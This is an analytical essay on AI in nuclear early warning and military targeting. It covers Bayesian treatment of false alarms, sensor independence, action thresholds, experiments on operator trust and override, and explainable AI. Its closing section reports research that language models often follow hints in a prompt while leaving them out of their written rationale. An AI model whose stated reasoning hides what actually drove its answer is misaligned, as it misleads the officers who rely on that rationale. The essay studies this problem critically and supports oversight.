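Targeting software has the same problem. Suppose a program marks 90 per cent of the trucks that carry rocket launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others. Where half the trucks carry launchers, about 95 per cent of the marked trucks are real targets. Where one truck in a hundred carries a launcher, only about 15 per cent of the trucks marked by the same program are real targets. At the illustrative sensor's error rates, Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq campaign would have seen about 41 of the 41,000 allied flights wrongly flagged as missiles, alongside the nine real missiles.

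### A second sensor or a second screen

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack, and its false alarms occur independently of the first sensor's. The officer multiplies the odds by 990 again, which raises them to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. In the count, the second sensor confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones.

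Even much weaker evidence can make a rare event likely when two independent sources agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the same person independently, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent.

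A second screen that shows the first sensor's data adds no evidence, because it will show the same missiles whether they are real or the result of a fault. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of an attack stays at 1 per cent. An officer who sees the two screens agree may still feel much surer that the attack is real.

Real sources often lie between these extremes, and even a small overlap in what fools them makes a second alarm much less convincing. If one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms comes from something that also fools the second, the probability that a warning is real after two alarms is about 47 per cent instead of 91. If one in ten does, it is about 9 per cent.

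If the second sensor should have seen the attack and reports nothing, the illustrative 1 per cent probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the clear satellite and radar feeds were such good grounds for dismissing the false attack of November 1979. Detecting nothing is strong evidence only once the sensor has had time to see an attack, so Petrov could learn little from the Soviet radars that showed nothing.

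### Dual phenomenology and fused sensors

The American rule of dual phenomenology is still in force, and Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. China is developing the ability to strike back on warning and will face the same risk of false signals.

Satellite and radar false alarms are independent because, as Hart and Goldwater explained, they have different physical causes. Sunlight can imitate the heat of a rocket motor without putting anything in front of a radar, and a falling rocket body can fool a radar without giving off that heat. But waiting for the radars takes time. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says ground radars detect a missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Until then the officer has only the satellite warning and,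 on the illustrative numbers, a 1 per cent probability that the attack is real.

A second satellite helps, but two satellites do not amount to dual phenomenology. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored set of American warning procedures from 2011, which newer ones may have replaced. Under these procedures, satellite coverage of an area is rated fully adequate only when two satellites can see all of it from different angles. A second angle should expose glare that affects one satellite, but not an error in software that processes the data from both.

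The same document shows how easily one detection can turn into two reports. The United States runs one warning system for attacks on North America and another for missiles fired at forces and allies abroad. Because the two systems share satellites and a ground station, a report from one may not confirm a report from the other. Sensors also send each message by more than one route in case a line fails, and the designers had the software delete the duplicates. Duplicate messages are easy to delete because they match, but two reports based on the same satellite image may look quite different.

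AI that combines data from several sensors can destroy the independence that the rule relies on. Saltini and colleagues describe software that already brings all the raw feeds together, and they expect AI to do more of this to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. But if one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, one flaw in the model can produce a false detection in both. The model may also learn to classify a faint radar echo as a missile because a satellite has just reported a launch, in which case the radar result doesn't independently confirm the launch. An officer who sees only one alert with one score cannot tell whether two sensors each detected something or one sensor produced a very strong signal.

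Fusion can also build the base rate into the score. The software that DIU wants would use intelligence reports as well as sensor data, so if those reports describe a tense week, the score may already reflect the tension. A commander who then takes the warning more seriously because the week has been tense counts the same information twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In their model, a fairly weak AI system that shares a moderate amount of evidence with its user makes the user's decisions worse than they would be without it, even though its output is informative. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that an error in one AI system can spread unnoticed through others connected to it. Leaders would then have no reason to suspect that two reports share an origin.

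A model that fuses both feeds has more information than a model with one, and its alerts may well be more accurate. Agahi suggests that AI could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. A fused alert might therefore deserve more trust than any single sensor's alarm, but it is still one source, so an officer applying dual phenomenology needs at least one reading that did not pass through the model.

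### The action threshold

Whether 91 per cent is enough depends on what the officer or commander would do about it. Let C be the loss from acting on a false warning, and B the loss from failing to act on a real one. If the warning has a probability p of being real, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and holding back costs p × B. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which works out as:

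act only if p > C / (B + C)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If C is 99 times B, the threshold is 99 per cent, so two independent alarms that together give a probability of 91 per cent are not enough. An alarm from a third independent sensor would raise the probability to about 99.99 per cent.

B covers only what a country loses by not launching at once, such as missiles destroyed in their silos and orders that never get through. It leaves out the damage from missiles already in flight, because launching in return does not stop them. A ratio of 99 therefore does not imply that a nuclear attack is a minor matter. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. If that is right, B is smaller than Cold War planners assumed and the threshold is higher.

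A country can also lower B on purpose. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that time pressure could make a president ignore a real attack or respond to a false one. He proposed letting the president order a delayed response. Falcone and colleagues support this because the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but it would stand if the president were killed. They admit that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel. They think the delay and the surviving communication channels would make this hard, which is plausible but impossible to test.

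Smaller steps have much lower thresholds. Suppose that starting a bomber force's engines on a false alarm does a thousandth of the harm of having the aircraft caught on the ground. The threshold is then about 0.1 per cent, so a single alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real is reason enough to start the engines. The controller who sent the Strategic Air Command's crews to their aircraft in June 1980 may therefore have acted sensibly on a warning that was almost certainly false. But C must include the danger that the other side notices and prepares to fire, which could make up most of C during a crisis.

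American doctrine already sets different thresholds for different warnings. According to Hayes, the rules for warning troops of short-range missiles put speed first and accept more false reports, because the troops have little time to react. Warnings of an attack on North America are supposed to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that any real information is that clear, and the procedures themselves state that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". An alert can therefore be good enough for warning troops but far too weak for nuclear retaliation, and an officer who treats it as meeting both standards has misread it, even if the missile is real.

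Waiting for more evidence is also an option if time allows. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies this to intelligence analysts, with a model of warning that has to balance false alerts against missed ones while allowing for the lead time that response plans assume.

### When an override improves the outcome

A single fact about the situation can outweigh a sensor. Suppose that both independent sensors report an attack, so the probability of a real one is 91 per cent, but that they report only five missiles. The officer believes that an enemy starting a nuclear war would almost always fire more, and estimates that five missiles would appear in only 1 per cent of real attacks but in half of the malfunctions that fool both sensors. Of the 98 real and 10 false double alarms in the count, about one real and five false ones would show five missiles, so the probability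 of an attack falls to about 16 per cent.

Petrov reasoned in roughly this way in 1983, though he had only one set of satellites to doubt. The result depends heavily on the number 50, which is a judgment about an enemy's plans. If a warning of five missiles were only 5 times likelier in a malfunction than in a real attack, the probability would be 66 per cent. The small number of missiles would also become useless as a cue if an enemy learned that officers dismissed small attacks and planned one for that reason.

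Suppose the rule in this example is to act on every double alarm, but an officer may reject some of them. Rejecting an alarm doesn't affect the others, so the overrides help only if the share of real attacks among the rejected alarms is below the threshold C / (B + C). An officer who rejects alarms at random will, on average, reject 91 real ones for every 9 false ones. That helps only if acting on every double alarm was already a bad rule.

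To do better than the rule, the officer has to identify alarms that are less reliable than average. That requires either having information the system lacks or judging those cases more accurately than the system does, perhaps because it misreads data that both can see. Otherwise, an override may be right by luck, but allowing such overrides does not improve overall results.

Work on people and algorithms outside the military supports this condition. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that, in its model, a person and an algorithm together can beat the better of the two if each is better at something, but not if one is always at least as good as the other. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that people who did no better than algorithms on average were still more accurate than the best available one on particular cases, and that these cases could be identified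 in advance. It also suggests looking for such expertise by asking whether an expert can tell apart two cases whose data look identical to the algorithm. An officer who knows that a test is scheduled for this morning can do that. An officer who only feels uneasy might be able to, but this would need checking. Experiments give better evidence than arithmetic about how well military operators do in practice.

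Designers of military warning software could withhold some sources from it so that the officer has separate information to check it against. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the algorithm used a family's history but had no explicit information about the current concern, which the caseworkers had. The caseworkers and the algorithm complemented each other, and the paper suggests that this division of information may have helped. Withholding sources would probably reduce accuracy, and the loss might be too great in air defence, where a crew may have no time to use the extra information.

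Modernisation can make warnings harder to check. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant who used to test each missile warning against the raw sensor data, until new software made the data inaccessible. The sergeant still has the authority to doubt a warning but has lost the main basis for judging whether it is right.

In Amin and colleagues' model, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it. This happens sooner when the person and the AI rely on much the same evidence. The result is a serious argument against override in tasks such as recognising vehicles in clear images, where anyone can count the mistakes. It is a weaker argument for nuclear warning, because the model assumes the AI system's accuracy is known.

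### Numbers that nobody can measure

The probability that a warning is real depends partly on the prior probability of an attack, and people disagree enormously about that prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, so an officer can have a prior for an event that has never happened, but two officers may still disagree. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly. In 1979 and early 1980 the United States held roughly 100 conferences a year on possible threats to North America. If the yearly chance of a real attack had been 1 per cent, about one conference in 10,000 would have been about a real attack. That figure is probably too high, because Lundgren's total also covers wars that grow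 out of other wars or begin with a mistake. Someone more optimistic could easily defend one conference in a million.

The table applies the same illustrative sensors to different priors.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms showing only five missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 16% |
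| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

Two officers could see the same two alarms, and one could reasonably put the chance of an attack at about even while the other thought it nearly certain. The last row might describe a severe crisis. Officers are right to raise the prior in a crisis, because an attack really is more likely then, but doing so also makes a false alarm much more dangerous. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and needed very little evidence to conclude that one was happening.

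The sensors' error rates also change in a crisis. According to Hayes, there are between 6 and 20 missile launches during a quiet shift at an American warning base, but there have been hundreds in a day in recent wars. In peacetime, an operator on the system that covers forces abroad must take two separate actions to release a warning, to prevent accidents. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. An enemy or a terrorist group might also plant false signals, and a competent one would try to fool both sensors at once. Suppose that in a crisis the prior probability of an attack rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, and each sensor gives ten times as many false alarms. After two independent alarms, the probability of a real attack is then 91 per cent, the same as in calm times. An officer who adjusted only the prior would put it at 99.9 per cent.

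Measuring these rates would require many real attacks. To be 95 per cent confident that a sensor detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need about 300 in a row without a miss. Ordinary launches and missile tests are frequent enough to measure how well a sensor detects a single missile in good conditions, but nobody has data on hundreds arriving together while an enemy jams the radars. Falcone and colleagues expect developers to use simulations instead, whose accuracy depends on intelligence about enemy weapons. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

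In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro wanted AI to classify launches and work out flight paths, because each minute saved gives the president another minute to decide. Paul Scharre replied that there is no training data for nuclear war, and that a system could do well throughout peacetime, gain its users' trust, and then fail in the first real crisis. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles.

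Mineiro has the better case on flight paths, since a missile obeys the same physics in war and peace, but Scharre has the better case on whether a set of signals amounts to an attack. Newer systems could disprove Scharre's much broader claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations. Even then, the shortage of crisis data would remain a problem, because people would still have to test a system on unfamiliar situations to know how far to trust it.

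Even a well-measured average error rate may be a poor guide to the case in front of an operator. Amoroso and colleagues repeat a press report that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of the people it marked, some of whom had only a loose connection to a militant group or none. If the errors were concentrated among men who share a name or a telephone with a militant, the risk of error would be far above 10 per cent for them and far below it for everyone else. Test results for each kind of case would help a reviewer much more than the average, provided the testers had thought of the right kinds.

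## Do operators override too rarely or too often?

Good test results for each kind of case help only if reviewers respond to them sensibly, and many writers on military AI expect that they will not. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into "rubber-stamping". Others fear that soldiers will ignore software that is more accurate than they are. Until recently, few experiments had tested either claim on military participants. In the new ones, people were more sceptical of AI than warnings about automation bias suggest. But the experiments do not closely reproduce the conditions of a wartime targeting cell, and some count errors in a way that may overstate participants' scepticism.

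### Aircraft identification at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to say whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. The two could be told apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, the cadets classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

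After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in 2024. People who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a little tended to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in this sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

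To count errors, they used only the five easier pictures, where a participant could check the advice against the visible features.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often. The percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the error could not occur. The AI was right about half the time, so cadets who received wrong advice followed it in roughly 8 per cent of cases. In a regression that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

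The figures for rejected advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 trials with advice whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The table reports almost exactly that number. The 229 "rejections" therefore probably include many trials in which cadets had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

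It is also hard to call this algorithm aversion, because the adviser was no more reliable than a coin toss. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them would have done better by ignoring it. They had no way of knowing that the advice was poor, but because it was, the experiment cannot show that they overrode good advice too often.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that it had not. They did so almost as often for a human adviser (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). The young members of the public responded neither to what they were told about testing nor to the type of adviser.

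Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets were relying on a claim they could not check. Relying on such a claim is sensible when it is honest, but a supplier or commander could get a poor system accepted by exaggerating its testing.

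### Whether training made the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the West Point result as evidence that training works. The researchers also believe this but say they cannot prove it. They argue that West Point teaches every cadet about AI, whatever their major, and that cadets have a strong reason to learn to use such systems well because they expect to use them in combat.

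The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets in 2025. The course director emailed 529 cadets, of whom 236 volunteered and earned a little course credit. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

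The gap between cadets and the public remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, so the cadets' skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it. But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, better-informed participants would probably have made fewer mistakes. General military training, the academy's selection of its students, or greater effort on a task close to their future work could explain the gap equally well. To test whether lessons about AI help, researchers would have to give them to a randomly chosen group of cadets and then compare that group with other cadets on the same task.

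If the earlier finding about people who know a little about AI also holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could lead those who distrust it to trust it too much. This risk matters for a system like Maven, which has many new users.

The content of training probably matters more than the amount. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective remedies make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. They also cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a long run of correct recommendations has little reason to keep checking. Trainers would therefore have to deliberately include wrong recommendations and tell trainees afterwards which ones were wrong.

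Training would also have to include correct recommendations that look wrong, or trainees would learn only to be suspicious. International commitments mostly neglect the risk that operators will reject correct recommendations. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias, but its provision on training does not mention the opposite error.

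### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

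Participants considered proposed strikes with different levels of expected harm to civilians, using intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers did not assume whether officers would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

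Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants also saw more detailed information, apparently three pieces of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that this eliminated the gap between AI and human analysts, while the study's abstract describes a reduction. Neither gives the size of the gap, and with so many participants even a modest one could be statistically significant. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

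The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but they compared AI with human analysts, not with the truth. Approving fewer AI-based strikes was an error only if the AI's intelligence was as good as the analysts' and participants had reason to think so. An officer can ask an analyst how they know something, which is a fair reason to trust the analyst more than software that offers only a conclusion. The second experiment fits this explanation, since the gap shrank once participants could see some of the data behind the recommendation.

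This does not show that the extra data improved their decisions. The gap could close because people became more willing to approve well-founded strikes, or because a few supporting details made any strike look well founded. The reported outcome is willingness to approve strikes, which is consistent with both explanations. According to the abstract, though, the added information led to more thoughtful evaluations.

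Some influences on the participants had nothing to do with AI. Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprinted the abstract, and a commenter who had looked at the full paper reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is right, even a perfectly designed screen would leave large differences between approving officers.

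In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied more senior people, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic-level decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight. Lushenko concludes that his findings contradict the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines.

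The conclusion reasonably describes the officers' attitudes, but what people say about AI may not reliably predict what they do with it. At West Point, participants' stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. Lushenko also cites a simulated drone-strike experiment by Holbrook and colleagues (2024) as an example of people trusting AI too much in decisions to kill.

### Labels on video in Australia

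Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested in Australia whether AI would affect soldiers who could see the target for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, they put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger carrying a rifle, another gun, a camera or a phone approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The trainees clicked to shoot or let the clip finish, and their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips the researchers added labels like those that image-recognition software puts on objects, and half of these labels were wrong.

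The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. After the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27, but the labels still made no significant difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller results. With clear video, the trainees decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. With blurred video, they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 per cent, against 69.4 per cent with correct ones.

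These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of labels. By a rough calculation, labels would have had to change the share of correct decisions by about 8 percentage points in the first round, and about 12 in the second, to stand out from chance. An effect as large as the one wrong advice had on the West Point cadets could easily have gone unnoticed.

The trainees ignored the labels even though they were not doing well without them. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision with clear video was about 94 per cent when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only about 32 per cent when the same person carried an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, roughly two thirds of the trainees would have shot someone holding a camera. The report also says that the trainees tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Most were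 confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one.

A correct label could have saved many of the people with cameras, but the trainees had good reason to be wary because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. The researchers suggest that this warning may have led some trainees to disregard the labels altogether. They also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot separate them because every trainee received the warning.

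### Why reports from the field look so different

Accounts from Gaza describe much more deference. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes an Israeli officer who made the 20-second checks on Lavender's output and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military rejects this account, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's position that trained people make the decisions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

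But the testimony and the experiments could both be accurate. Suppose officers approve 97 of every 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 90 of every 100 proposed by AI. A researcher comparing the two rates would find algorithm aversion, while a journalist watching the officers approve nine out of ten AI targets would report rubber-stamping. The Israeli study rules out a preference for AI over human analysts among its participants, but not a habit of approving whatever either one proposes.

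The participants also differed from operators in the field. Cadets in a classroom have no history with the system, and the 2,015 military personnel were probably not all targeting officers. The experiments were too short to reproduce the experience of someone who has approved several hundred recommendations from the same software and heard of few mistakes. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its AI was wrong too often for participants to trust it. Lavender's reported error rate was much lower, and Lyell and Coiera's evidence suggests that this makes complacency more likely.

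It also matters whether people see the advice before or after they form their own judgment. The West Point cadets identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, so they had their own answer to defend. A targeting analyst usually starts with the software's suggestion and has to look for reasons against it. Asking people to commit to a judgment first may be a useful safeguard. Because every cadet did this, the experiment may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice when the advice comes first.

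It is hard to say whether the higher stakes of combat would make operators override more or less often than participants in experiments do. Participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual, which one commenter on Schneier's blog raised as a possible reason for the Israeli result. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which would make real targeting officers more sceptical than the participants. But a soldier who is angry or afraid might worry much more about letting an enemy escape than about hitting the wrong person. An experiment cannot ethically reproduce those conditions, so this will probably remain uncertain.

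Warnings beforehand probably made some participants more sceptical. The Australian trainees were told that the labels could be wrong, and the West Point cadets were told half the time that their adviser was still in testing. Soldiers who receive a new system in wartime are more likely to hear that it works. Warnings are easy to give, so it matters whether they make people check more carefully or merely ignore the system. The Australian results look more like people ignoring it.

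Perhaps the biggest difference is that participants in the experiments were under no pressure to produce more targets and lost nothing by rejecting a recommendation, whereas superiors reportedly judged Israeli targeting staff by their output. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms under which subordinates adopt AI, and that people may trust it partly because they see others doing so. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the instruction, not from any individual's automation bias. They suggest studying this through experiments with teams.

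Training an analyst to be less deferential does little good if the analyst already wants to reject more targets and the unit's quota prevents it. The near-automatic approval that reporters describe might come from automation bias, obedience or lack of time, which all look the same from the outside. An experiment that gave otherwise identical groups different quotas could start to separate these causes.

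None of these experiments tested whether people miss threats that the system fails to flag. Psychologists call this an error of omission, as distinct from an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could reveal only errors of commission, because participants always identified the aircraft for themselves and the control group had no chance to revise an answer. In Australia, some clips had no labels, but the trainees may have assumed that the software was switched off, rather than that it was running and had found nothing.

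Omission errors may well be the more serious problem in missile warning and air defence, where crews mostly watch screens that show no threat. An operator who relies on the alarm may stop checking the raw data, and if the alarm then misses a threat, the operator has no output to override. The low rate of automation bias at West Point is not evidence about operators in this situation.

### Two errors, not one

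Two rates describe an operator's record better than the common description of operators as trusting a system too much or too little. One is how often they follow the system when it is wrong, and the other is how often they reject it when it is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and compare three imaginary operators.

| Operator | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected |
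|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects 30 per cent at random | 70 | 270 |
| Checks each one, catching half the wrong ones but rejecting 5 per cent of the right ones | 50 | 45 |

If the operator in the first row is told to be more sceptical but given no better way of checking recommendations, they will probably behave like the operator in the second row. Automation bias falls by 30 per cent, but the operator also rejects 270 more good recommendations. Only the operator in the third row has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A study that measured only automation bias would record an improvement in both the second and third rows.

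Whether the second operator is better than the first depends, like the action threshold, on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting three in ten recommendations at random could be an improvement if each wrong strike kills a family and each wrong rejection only lets a truck escape until the next day. It would be a disaster if the recommendations are warnings of incoming missiles and the crew's lives depend on them.

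Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two errors need separate remedies, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but did not accept correct advice more readily. Doubts about how they counted rejections weaken this evidence. The Israeli result is consistent with their conclusion, because giving participants more data reduced their aversion to AI and the researchers found no automation bias. The argument in the table does not depend on either study.

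Real cases can also be hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, although the crew seem to have believed that they were agreeing with Aegis. Investigators who classified the case as aversion would recommend more trust in the software, but if they concluded that the crew had misread their screens, they would recommend a better display instead.

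## Does an explanation help people decide when to override?

In many experiments, explanations have made people accept more recommendations, both good and bad. Explanations are meant to help an officer reject badly founded recommendations and accept the rest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped make this idea prominent as explainable AI, or XAI. It promised machine-learning systems with "the ability to explain their rationale", a claim that the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) quotes with some scepticism.

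### What a system can show

Image-recognition software can highlight the parts of a picture that most affected its result, usually as a heatmap. An analyst looking at a truck marked as a launcher can then see whether the software relied on the launch tubes or only on the trees behind them. If it relied on the trees, the analyst has a good reason to delete the target. But a heatmap doesn't show why those parts of the picture pointed to a launcher. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes a classifier's two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they looked almost the same.

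Highlights also draw attention away from the rest of the picture. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms. Heatmaps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but tended to make them over-diagnose when it was wrong, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier research indicating that misleading pictures may also persuade people more than misleading text does.

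A confidence score is the most compact explanation and probably the easiest to misread. It is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90 of every 100 trucks marked at 90 per cent carry launchers. An operator can use such a score to decide which targets to check first. But calibration depends on the base rate. If a score of 95 per cent is about right where half the trucks carry launchers, the same score will be far too high where few of them do.

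Experiments have given mixed results on whether confidence scores help. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions when a prediction came with information about uncertainty than when it came alone. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions, found no benefit from confidence information. Part of the difficulty is that operators have to know what the score measures, as with NORAD's "system confidence" in 1979.

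Language models can also convey confidence through wording alone, without giving a number. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on about 65 per cent of the answers that a model had worded with certainty. The researchers estimated that people would rely on a wrong, confidently worded answer 40 per cent of the time with the weakest model tested and nearly 10 per cent of the time with the strongest. These models are now old, but a more accurate model may still word its remaining errors with confidence.

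The reports behind a target give an operator the most to check. An analyst can open the satellite image, look at its date, and ask the unit that intercepted a call what the speaker said. A list of sources can still mislead by leaving out reports that point the other way, or by citing a genuine report that does not support the conclusion. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants lost confidence in ChatGPT's answers when links were broken or sources looked disreputable, but their final answer still matched the chatbot's wrong one in 9 of 13 instances.

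A system can also show similar past cases, such as five earlier buildings with the same pattern of vehicles and phone traffic, and what they turned out to be. The analyst can then judge whether the resemblance is real. However, the software picks the cases, perhaps for features unrelated to military use, and the archive may be wrong. If staff recorded every building they struck as a confirmed headquarters, the similar buildings in the archive will all appear to have been headquarters. Romeo and Conti include one test in which 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions. Offering them several kinds of explanation, including past cases, did not significantly improve their ability to spot wrong recommendations.

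Finally, a language model can write out a rationale for its recommendation. Developers already advertise this use to armed forces, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can ask in plain English for clarification of an output. An officer can check each factual claim in a rationale, for instance by looking for the launch tubes it mentions, but it is much harder to check whether those claims led to the recommendation.

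### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Researchers can test whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests from 2023 and 2025, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

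A military request could easily contain a hint. Suppose a commander's note says a house is probably a headquarters, and the model agrees because of the note. Its rationale might cite vehicles, antennas and phone traffic but not the note. An officer who treats the rationale as support for the commander's suspicion has counted the suspicion twice.

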